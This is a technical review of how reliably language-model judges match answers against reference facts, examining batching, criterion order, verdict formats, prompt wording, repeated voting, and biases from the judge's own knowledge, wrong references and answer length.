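| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The best judges score close to the human average, but on coding transcripts that average combines two very different groups, and the hired annotators scored well above GPT-5.4. The scoring also favors the humans, because any label the two groups agreed on was treated as correct, even if both were wrong.

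Of the research criteria, the category on factual claims and content coverage most resembles fact matching. Gemini scored 93.8 in this category, and sixteen of the other 17 judges scored between 82.3 and 91.3. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 52.2, barely better than guessing.

Peng and colleagues then varied the prompt for six of the judges on a fifth of the cases, including about 169 coding cases. Only 17% of the coding criteria in the full benchmark are unmet, so the smaller set probably contains about 29 unmet ones, and balanced accuracy gives those 29 half of the weight. If they are spread evenly over the four categories, changing the verdict on one of them moves a judge's score by about 1.7 points, so small differences on the coding cases mean little.

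### Several criteria in one call

Batching means asking for several verdicts in one call. The table shows how batching changes the score, compared with one criterion per call, for four of the six judges.

| Domain and judge | 2 per call | 3 per call | 4 per call | 5 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | – |
| Research, DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | – |
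| Research, GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | – |
| Research, Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | – |
| Coding, Kimi K2.6 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| Coding, GLM-5.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Coding, Seed 2.0 Pro | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

On research reports, batching usually lowered scores by a few points, and the drop did not grow steadily with batch size. On coding transcripts, the drop was as large as 35 points. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge having to make several decisions over the same very long transcript, in which the relevant tool calls, edits and failed attempts are far apart.

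The coding losses are almost too large for that explanation. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full set of coding cases, so losing 35.4 points would put it near 45, below the 50 that a judge gets by calling every criterion met. Unreadable replies may have contributed, because Peng and colleagues assigned verdicts at random when a program could not read a reply, and one unreadable batched reply affects several verdicts. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because few criteria were unmet. The direction is clearer, because every judge lost points with four or five criteria per call.

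Zheng Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested batching on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Two small models wrote the answers, and two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, checked them either one criterion at a time or against the whole list at once. Batching lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of answering model, judge and subject.

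It also made the smaller judge more permissive. Qwen2.5-3B recognized more of the criteria that an answer met but wrongly accepted more of those it didn't meet. In fact matching, that would produce more false matches and inflate coverage recall. The effects on GPT-OSS-20B were much smaller.

The correct labels in this experiment came from a majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that vote. One of the three belongs to the same family as one of the judges, which could inflate that judge's measured accuracy. This overlap is less likely to explain the effect of batching, because both versions of the prompt were scored against the same labels.

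A third experiment, reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), found almost no overall loss in accuracy from judging the whole rubric in one call. It used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels, divided into nine test sets. Three fast, inexpensive models judged every pair twice, once with a single criterion per call and once with the whole rubric, giving 27 comparisons. The two methods were equally accurate to within five points in 16 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. Of the other four, two showed significantly higher accuracy with the whole rubric and two showed significantly lower accuracy. Only the gains remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

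Both gains came from a set of essays by English learners, which the judges graded on qualities such as syntax and vocabulary. All three judges graded these essays more harshly than the human raters did, and the whole-rubric prompt made two of them somewhat less harsh. This change in harshness has little to do with finding facts. RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers, is closer to that task because its criteria, at most eight per answer, ask whether the answer contains specific points. Each cell gives whole-rubric accuracy minus single-criterion accuracy, in percentage points.

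| Judge | RiceChem | All nine sets | All sets except the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.9 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.7 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +2.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

The whole-rubric prompt gave similar accuracy but changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. Part of this is ordinary variation, since repeating the identical whole-rubric request on a tenth of the texts changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts. On those texts, the share of verdicts that changed was 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points higher with the change of prompt than with a rerun. The extra changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out in the accuracy figures.

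Differences between the three experiments could explain their results. Rao and Callison-Burch used short texts, rubrics with few criteria, and recent judge models that reason before they reply. Batching did the most harm with very long transcripts, and it affected a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) more than one with 20 billion. A 400-word answer with ten reference facts is much more like a chemistry answer than a coding transcript, so a strong judge can probably check its facts together with little loss of accuracy.

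*RubricEval* (2026) found that judges on an instruction-following benchmark did better with one criterion at a time than with the whole checklist, which is a reason for caution about checking many facts in one prompt. The benchmark's labels came from an automated procedure designed to produce high-confidence labels on a large scale.

### What the batch consists of

A batch can contain several questions about one text or one question about several texts, and the two may give different results. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) tested models on classifying tweets. Six of the eight models kept their accuracy with up to 100 tweets per call, which cut costs by about 84%. Accuracy fell when the prompt asked for more labels per tweet. To check whether prompt length caused the drop, the researchers asked for only four labels and added filler text until the prompt was as long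 as the one that asked for 25. They found that the drop came from the extra labels rather than the length.

Fact matching resembles the harder case because each reference fact is another question about the same answer. The test suggests that an evaluator trying to make fewer calls should worry more about the number of facts than the length of the question or instructions.

Putting separate texts in the same prompt can also make verdicts less consistent. In *Judged in Company* (2026), models decided whether texts were harmful and graded short answers, with several items in each prompt. Dividing the same items into new random groups changed 14.8% of decisions by five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and 10.1% of decisions by four models with 14 to 32 billion. In the smaller models, both the neighboring texts and the model's own earlier verdicts influenced later verdicts. A judge that works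 through a list of reference facts also has its earlier verdicts in context when it writes each new one, so a wrong match early in the list could make later wrong matches more likely.

Training a model to check claims in batches may reduce the problems that batching causes. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a model trained to extract an answer's claims and check them all in a single pass, on average about 23 claims against 186 pieces of evidence. Its verdicts closely matched those of VeriScore, a pipeline that checks claims separately, and it was more than six times as fast. But this test measured precision, and it judged the model by its agreement with VeriScore, so the model could have learned VeriScore's mistakes.

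Batching reduces cost by less than it reduces the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests to judge one criterion at a time as to judge the whole rubric at once, but the cost was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high, depending on the model. They think this is mainly because a judge uses tokens to reason about every criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for text repeated from a previous request.

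### Position in the list

When one prompt contains all the criteria, a criterion's position in the list can affect its verdict. Zhang and colleagues divided each list into five equal parts and measured how much batching the criteria this way raised the share of "true" verdicts in each part. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share rose in all five parts, but much more in the early and middle parts than near the end. For GPT-OSS-20B, the share changed much less in every part.

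Reference lists often have a natural order. If the most important facts come first, a judge that is more permissive with early facts would overstate how well an answer covers them. Shuffling the list for each answer spreads this error over all the facts but doesn't remove it.

The order of the permitted verdicts can also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares choosing a score from a rubric to answering a multiple-choice question, and finds that judges tend to choose options at certain positions in the list, which vary by model. A few random reorderings of the options reduced the resulting error for most models, although agreement with human scores improved mainly for the models with a strong bias. A prompt that always lists "support" before "partial support" and "no support" could have this problem.

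None of these experiments varied the length or order of a list of reference facts, so they can't show whether TREC's limit of ten nuggets per call is too high, too low or unnecessary. An evaluator could easily test this by taking answers with human-labeled matches and having the judge check the same facts singly, in groups of five and all together, with several random orders for each group size. The evaluator should also repeat some requests unchanged, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation between runs for an effect of length or order.

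### Yes or no, or a score

A judge can give a true/false verdict on whether an answer meets each criterion, or it can rate how fully the answer does. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings were more accurate than verdicts in three of four settings with Qwen2.5-3B, but less accurate in all four with GPT-OSS-20B. They were more repeatable in seven of the eight settings.

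These results are hard to interpret because the two formats are scored differently. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, but a rating gets partial credit for being close, so a 7 scores 0.9 when the reference judges average 8. Repeatability is scored the same way, so a judge that alternates between 5 and 6 scores 0.9, while one that alternates between true and false scores 0. A judge that always answered 5 would be perfectly repeatable and would get at least half credit on every criterion. Some of the ratings' advantage in repeatability may therefore come from how it is measured.

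In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, in 87% of cases. On criteria with several ordered levels, it chose the exact level in only 38% to 58% of cases but came within one level in 85% to 93%. The higher exact agreement on factual accuracy could be due to the criterion's subject as easily as its yes/no format.

Finer scales have a clearer use when a judge grades whole answers. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) checked how often a judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its choice when it compared them directly. With Llama 3.1 70B and a five-point scale, 23.3% of the pairs conflicted. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, reduced this to 14.9%. Two answers with equal scores count as a conflict if the judge prefers one of them, so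 a scale that produces fewer ties will tend to produce fewer conflicts.

Coverage recall adds up many verdicts, so a fine scale for each fact is less necessary. With 20 reference facts, yes/no verdicts allow 21 different scores.

### Explanations before or after the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also had the judges explain before the verdict, explain after it, or give no explanation.

| Measure | Result |
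|---|---|
| Accuracy | Explaining afterwards was best in five of eight settings |
| Agreement between repeated calls | Giving no explanation was best overall |
| Same verdict under strict, neutral and lenient instructions | Explaining afterwards was best in seven of eight |
| Explanation supports the verdict | Explaining afterwards beat explaining first in seven of eight |

A model writes from beginning to end, so an explanation can inform its verdict only if it comes first. However, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then stick to it. When the judges explained their verdicts afterwards instead of first, they accepted more criteria, both rightly and wrongly, so part of the change is a shift toward answering "true".

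The last row of the table deserves less weight than it appears to. A judge that explains its verdict after giving it can write an explanation that fits the verdict well but has nothing to do with how it reached that verdict.

In *RubricEval*, by contrast, explicit reasoning raised the judges' accuracy. The results may be compatible, because giving a judge room to reason differs from asking it for a short justification. Many current models also reason at length before they write a reply, so the order of the fields in the reply should matter less for them. The matching prompt for the film example asks for the verdict before the quotations, which fits the results for small judges, but nobody has tested that order on fact lists.

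### Strict and flexible wording

When Peng and colleagues reviewed the strongest judges' mistakes, they found two main kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence as complete. For example, Qwen3.5-27B accepted a table row that lacked the required study title and statistical test. In other cases, the judge added a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer describing how GitHub filters out code that matches public code, because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. When a judge is matching facts, accepting partial evidence produces false matches, and adding requirements produces missed ones.

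A prompt that discourages one kind of mistake may encourage the other. Peng and colleagues tried adding a strict instruction, which required explicit and complete coverage, and a flexible one, which told the judge to accept equivalent wording. The table shows the change in score from the default prompt, with the judges ordered by their score on coding.

| Judge | Research, flexible | Research, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
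|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

On research reports, no change exceeded four points. The default prompt already included instructions to accept paraphrases and reject partial coverage, so the flexible instruction added little. On coding transcripts, strict wording helped the two weakest judges considerably. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording, but the table only partly supports this, because Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six judges on coding, lost 9.2 points with the same strict wording.

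No prompt wording was best for every judge, so an evaluator who changes the judge needs to test the prompt again. Rewording also did not fix Xinran Zhang's answer-side prompt, which still directed the judge to the answer's own facts.

### Whether a judge repeats its verdicts

The same judge can return different verdicts for an identical prompt. Models usually generate each word partly at random, which is called sampling, and a different word early in the reply can change the verdict.

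*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency by putting about 100 yes/no criteria for a financial report into a single prompt and running it three times. A criterion's consistency is the share of its three verdicts that agree with the majority. The mean over 6,625 criteria was 0.970.

With three yes/no verdicts, a criterion's consistency can only be 1 or 2/3, so a mean of 0.970 implies that 9% of the criteria got one dissenting verdict. Two runs chosen at random would disagree on about 6% of the criteria. Repeating the whole-rubric requests on RiceChem changed a similar share of verdicts, 4% to 5%. Verdicts changed more often for criteria about insight (10.0%) than for criteria about following instructions (6.9%). All the replies were readable, so long lists do not necessarily break the format.

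This shows that a judge can give consistent results on 100 criteria, but not that those results are correct. Suppose two judges each check the four film directors three times. Judge A relies on shared names and titles. Judge B reads the facts properly but sometimes makes mistakes.

| Reference fact | Correct verdict | Judge A, three runs | Judge B, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellini | Covered | No, no, no | Yes, yes, yes |
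| Boleslawski | Covered | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, no, yes |
| Bergman | Not covered | Yes, yes, yes | No, no, no |
| Godard | Not covered | Yes, yes, yes | No, yes, no |

Judge A has a consistency of 1.0 but gets only 3 of 12 verdicts right, while Judge B has a consistency of 0.83 and gets 10 right. In every run, Judge A misses Fellini because the answer calls him "Il Maestro" and accepts Bergman because his son has the same surname, so running it again would make these mistakes look more certain without correcting them.

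Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts and a panel of three models judge 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report. The majority verdicts of the two groups agreed on 90.4% of the pairs. On the 2,867 pairs where each group was unanimous, they agreed 98.7% of the time. Unanimity among different models is therefore a useful sign that their verdict matches human judgment, at least in this field. The researchers then kept only criteria on which the model panel was unanimous for all ten reports, which eliminated about three quarters of the 14,450 candidates. They call the final set "gold" but specify that the word means reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

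Older and smaller judges were much less repeatable. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on SummaC, a benchmark for judging whether a summary is consistent with its source article. It measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha and compared the verdicts with human labels.

| Judge | Alpha between runs | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
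|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy can stay steady between runs while individual verdicts change, so an evaluator who looks only at total accuracy will not notice the changes. The DeepSeek model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points between runs, but its alpha of 0.63 means that many verdicts changed.

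With sampling switched off, a judge always chooses its most likely next word, so the same prompt should get the same reply. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that this lowers accuracy, but the result differs from a single ordinary run by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the variation between runs. The drop is clearer when compared with a majority vote, at 1.4 to 3.0 points. Fixed output also hides uncertainty, because a verdict that the judge would have reversed in four runs out of ten looks as firm as any other.

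### What repeated votes can correct

Majority voting runs the same prompt several times and keeps the most common verdict. Let p be the probability that a single call gives the correct verdict on a particular fact. If the calls are independent, the probability that the majority of k votes is correct, for odd k, is

P(k) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k.

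| Probability that one call is correct | Three votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Voting improves accuracy on facts the judge usually gets right and lowers it on facts the judge usually gets wrong. With voting, Judge B's occasional errors disappear and all its verdicts are correct, while Judge A gets only one verdict out of four right.

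Peng and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On coding transcripts, three votes improved the six judges' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points. With nine votes, five of the judges gained 0.6 to 4.0 points over a single call, little more than with three or five. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points with three votes, but with nine it scored 3.6 points lower than with a single call. It was usually wrong on 19.8% of the coding criteria, and its accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero is true by definition, since Peng and colleagues identified these criteria from the same nine votes, but the formula predicts the earlier decline. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points.

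Voting is also a poor remedy for the effects of batching. In *Judged in Company*, voting over nine orders of the same batch left more than half of the changed decisions uncorrected in the smaller models. Even a majority vote over fifteen independent batches did not reproduce the verdicts the models gave when they judged items singly, because batching had shifted the verdicts systematically. An evaluator who can afford nine calls would do better to use them on smaller batches than on nine votes over a large one.

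Votes from different models could correct more errors if the models make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues emphasize that three of the strongest judges shared only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. That overlap is low, but higher than we would expect if the errors were independent. If two judges each erred at random on 8% of the cases, they would share only about 4% of the errors made by either one.

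Rao and Callison-Burch found much more overlap in errors when they compared their three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. On the 84 graded cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Taking the middle verdict of the three language models did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the nine test sets. But an evaluator without human labels wouldn't know which judge is most accurate, so a panel may still be a reasonable precaution.

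Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On the graded test sets, the judges used criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions. If the raters applied a convention that the rewritten criteria leave out, every judge would miss it in the same way. Adding votes or models would not help then, but stating the convention in the prompt might help.

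## When the judge's knowledge, the reference or the writing style distorts the verdict

A matching prompt instructs the judge to decide whether a generated fact conveys a reference fact, not whether either is true. But the judge has usually learned something about the subject in training, and that knowledge can change its verdict. Suppose the reference list in the film example mistakenly credited *8½* to Michelangelo Antonioni. An answer with the same mistake would match the list, but a judge might wrongly reject the match because it knows Fellini made the film.

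Knowledge can also produce false matches. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested whether models could tell if one statement entails another. The models were more likely to report an entailment when they also classified the second statement as true, even when the researchers had replaced the first statement with a random one, so the right answer was always no. When a model matches facts, the second statement is the reference fact, which is normally true and often well known. The models tested are old, but the task is closer to fact matching than the tasks in most later studies.

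### Swapping the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judges with deliberately wrong reference answers. It used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. Each question had two references, the original and a swapped one, and two written answers, one matching each reference. This gives four pairings of reference and answer.

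One question is how many UC schools (University of California campuses) there are. The original reference is 10 and the swapped one is 126. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave the right verdict in each case across all SciQ questions.

| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | There are 10 | Correct | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | There are 126 | Incorrect | 97.6% | 95.2% |
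| 126 | There are 10 | Incorrect | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| 126 | There are 126 | Correct | 14.0% | 98.8% |

The right verdict depends only on whether the answer agrees with the reference, so the judge doesn't need to know anything about California.

Lee and colleagues measure the damage with an accuracy gap, which is a judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, a gap of 2.3. (GPT-4o's first two figures in the table average 97.0%, not 98.5%, a small inconsistency in the published results.)

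GPT-4o's errors had a clear pattern, even though its accuracy of 49.8% was close to guessing. When the reference was swapped, it usually rejected both the answer that matched the swapped reference and the one that matched the original. It seems to have accepted an answer mainly when the answer agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small reasoning model, had a similar accuracy of 58.3% but usually accepted both answers. It accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and correctly rejected only 24.0% of those that matched the original. GPT-4o's errors would lower a coverage score by missing real matches, while Qwen's would raise it by counting false ones.

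### Which judges followed the reference

The SciQ figures above come from random swaps, in which the new reference is another question's answer of the same type, such as a person or a number. Some of these swaps are absurd. In a question about the best goalkeeper, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, replaced Gianluigi Buffon. In plausible swaps, GPT-5 instead wrote a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, and the researchers kept only the answers that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

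The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 16.5 |
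| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable, which fits the results for judges that don't reason at length before replying. The gap on random SciQ swaps was 42.3 points for the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 57.6 points for the largest.

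The reasoning models don't fit this pattern. The larger Qwen "think" model had a smaller gap than the smaller one on all four datasets with random swaps, and GPT-5 had almost no gap. Larger size may help reasoning models, but two Qwen models are weak evidence, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for us to tell what reduced the gap. With a current reasoning model as the judge, the problem will probably be much smaller than GPT-4o's results suggest.

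The plausible swaps also matter more in practice, because mistakes in real reference lists are rarely absurd. Even GPT-4o's gap was 8.4 to 22.0 points with these swaps, depending on the dataset.

### Whether knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they took questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly disappeared, so the judges could follow a swapped reference when it agreed with what they had learned.

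This result supports the explanation less than it seems to. On these questions, the original reference is the one that conflicts with the judges' knowledge. If judges always favored their own knowledge over the reference, they should have done worse with the original reference, reversing the gap. Perhaps the judges' knowledge was weak on these questions, which would also explain why their answers differed from the reference.

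The researchers then replaced the answers to questions about people with either very famous or obscure names. The gap was larger with famous names for every judge. Lee and colleagues suggest that a judge has stronger associations with a famous person, so the conflict is more obvious. They also sorted the FreshQA questions by how quickly the answers change. The gap was smallest for fast-changing facts, which a judge is least likely to have learned firmly in training.

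The researchers also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o gave the right verdict with the standard prompt but the wrong one when told to reason first. In all 50, the written reasoning overrode the reference. In one case, the swapped reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the match. The 50 cases illustrate the error but don't show how common it is, because the researchers selected only cases where the verdict had gone wrong.

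### Prompts that tried to fix it

Lee and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. In the direct prompt, they told the judge to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge. In another, they included worked examples of swapped references. In the other two, they had the judge reason before its verdict, either once or several times with a majority vote. The table gives the accuracy gap in points.

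| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Direct instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning first, with voting | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

No prompt closed the gap. The direct instruction narrowed it on every dataset, though only slightly for plausible swaps. Asking the judge to reason first narrowed the gap for plausible swaps but widened it for random swaps on every dataset except PopQA. This may be because an absurd reference is easier to reject when the judge writes out its reasoning.

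The instruction is easy to add to a matching prompt, so it is worth including. Explicit instructions also helped in a study where the references were good. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had eleven models choose the better of two answers. Average agreement with human choices was 72.3% with a basic prompt, 74.0% with a reference but little guidance on using it, and 79.1% with detailed guidance. The detailed prompt also listed other things to check, so the guidance on the reference may not account for the whole gain.

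In all of Lee and colleagues' swapped-reference tests, the judge graded one short answer against one reference, so applying the results to matching lists of facts is an inference. A long list might make the problem worse by leaving less attention for each comparison. But the study's grading prompt used "correct" as a label, and a prompt that asks for matches between numbered facts gives the judge less reason to decide whether an answer is correct.

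The same error can occur without a deliberate swap, though one small check suggests it is rare. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", was ambiguous, and the reference named only the actress who played the girl in the 2003 film. The judge accepted an answer saying that the two characters have no names, which is true but doesn't match the reference.

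### When the reference itself is wrong

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error. That makes sense when testing whether a judge follows the reference, but real references contain mistakes. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark. They found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

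They corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with answers by financial professionals. Human annotators then marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers excluded the 14% without a clear consensus. Five models judged the rest. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, when it graded one answer at a time.

| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
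|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a correct reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer. The same was true of the other four judges, whose kappas on questions they had failed were 0.03 to 0.18 without a reference and 0.56 to 0.69 with a human-written one. Using the judge's own answer as the reference is risky, as *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found, because a judge that got the question wrong will then penalize correct answers.

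*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found a similar result with twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. Removing the detailed grading criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer too lowered agreement among six judges from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on questions they could solve themselves, such as a math problem. Lin had no human grades, so these figures measure consistency rather than accuracy.

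A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues compared five kinds of reference across all the judges, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified by people | 0.61 |
| From a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

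An evaluator can have a model draft the references as long as people check them. Judges largely ignored unrelated references, but they often followed slightly wrong ones and so rejected correct answers.

The low kappa of 0.21 partly reflects good behavior, at least by Lee and colleagues' standard, because the judges mostly followed the wrong references they were given. A judge that always followed them would have rejected nearly every answer, and its kappa with the experts would have been about zero. The judges scored higher partly because they sometimes departed from the references. Most of these departures were mistakes, such as claiming that an answer agreed with the reference when it didn't, but in some cases a judge identified the error in the reference and gave the correct verdict.

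The judge should follow the reference over its own knowledge when the reference defines the correct answer, as with a company's current refund policy, the plot of a novel, or the name of an official who took office after the judge's training ended. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether answers are true, letting the judge overrule a mistaken reference can keep a correct answer from being marked wrong.

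Even then, silent overruling is a problem for coverage recall, which is supposed to compare every system with the same list. A judge might overrule a reference fact for one system's answer and follow it for another's. A safer design would have the judge match the reference facts as written and flag any that look wrong in a separate field. The evaluator could then correct the list and score all the answers again. Neither study tested this design.

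Incomplete references cause a different error, the rejection of correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined judgments of 624 answers to factual questions. Judges that compared answers with references wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted only 5, so a match was more trustworthy than a failure to match. Most of the wrong rejections occurred because the reference left out an acceptable answer. Judges that also received retrieved facts gave much higher scores to correct answers missing from the references.

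Fact lists with interchangeable items, such as the traditional dishes, are prone to the same error. Retrieved facts could confirm that an unlisted dish is correct, but someone would still have to decide whether it should count.

### Longer answers

Longer answers usually convey more reference facts, so a correlation between length and coverage doesn't show that a judge is biased. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) makes this point about research reports, which ranged from about 1,800 words for Perplexity to more than 7,500 for Gemini. Longer reports tended to meet more criteria, at least partly because they contained more information.

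Lin's exam study shows that a correlation between answer length and score can be misleading. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, but they also covered more of what the question asked for. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were about 520 characters long and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 230, yet the two models had nearly the same average score.

A more direct test is to add words without adding content. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Chinese financial reports scored on detailed yes/no checks. Padding did not detectably raise scores, while deleting relevant material lowered scores on the affected questions. Xinran Zhang also found that padding answers changed few verdicts.

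Another approach is to ask every model to write to the same length. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reran seven models on 24 research tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Differences in knowledge coverage remained, but the models' ranking changed somewhat. This doesn't necessarily mean the original ranking was biased, because a length target also tests how well a model chooses what to include, and some models missed the target by more than others.

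In these studies, judges checked an answer against specific criteria or an official answer, which is close to fact matching. The studies found little sign that judges reward length itself. Most of the evidence for length and style bias comes from judgments of whole answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers and found style biases that could distort model rankings, for example by disadvantaging models that use less Markdown. In an experiment on medical answers, some judges gave high scores even to long responses that the researchers had paired with unrelated questions.

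When a judge decides which answer is better, it can reward anything it associates with quality, including length and tidy headings. This is less of a risk when it looks for one fact. Giving the judge extracted facts instead of running text also removes most of the formatting and tone. Style could still affect the verdict indirectly if the extraction step handles plain sentences better than ornate ones, but these studies didn't test for that.

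### A judge's own model family

Judges also tend to favor answers written by the same model or a related one, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because the favored answers may actually be better.

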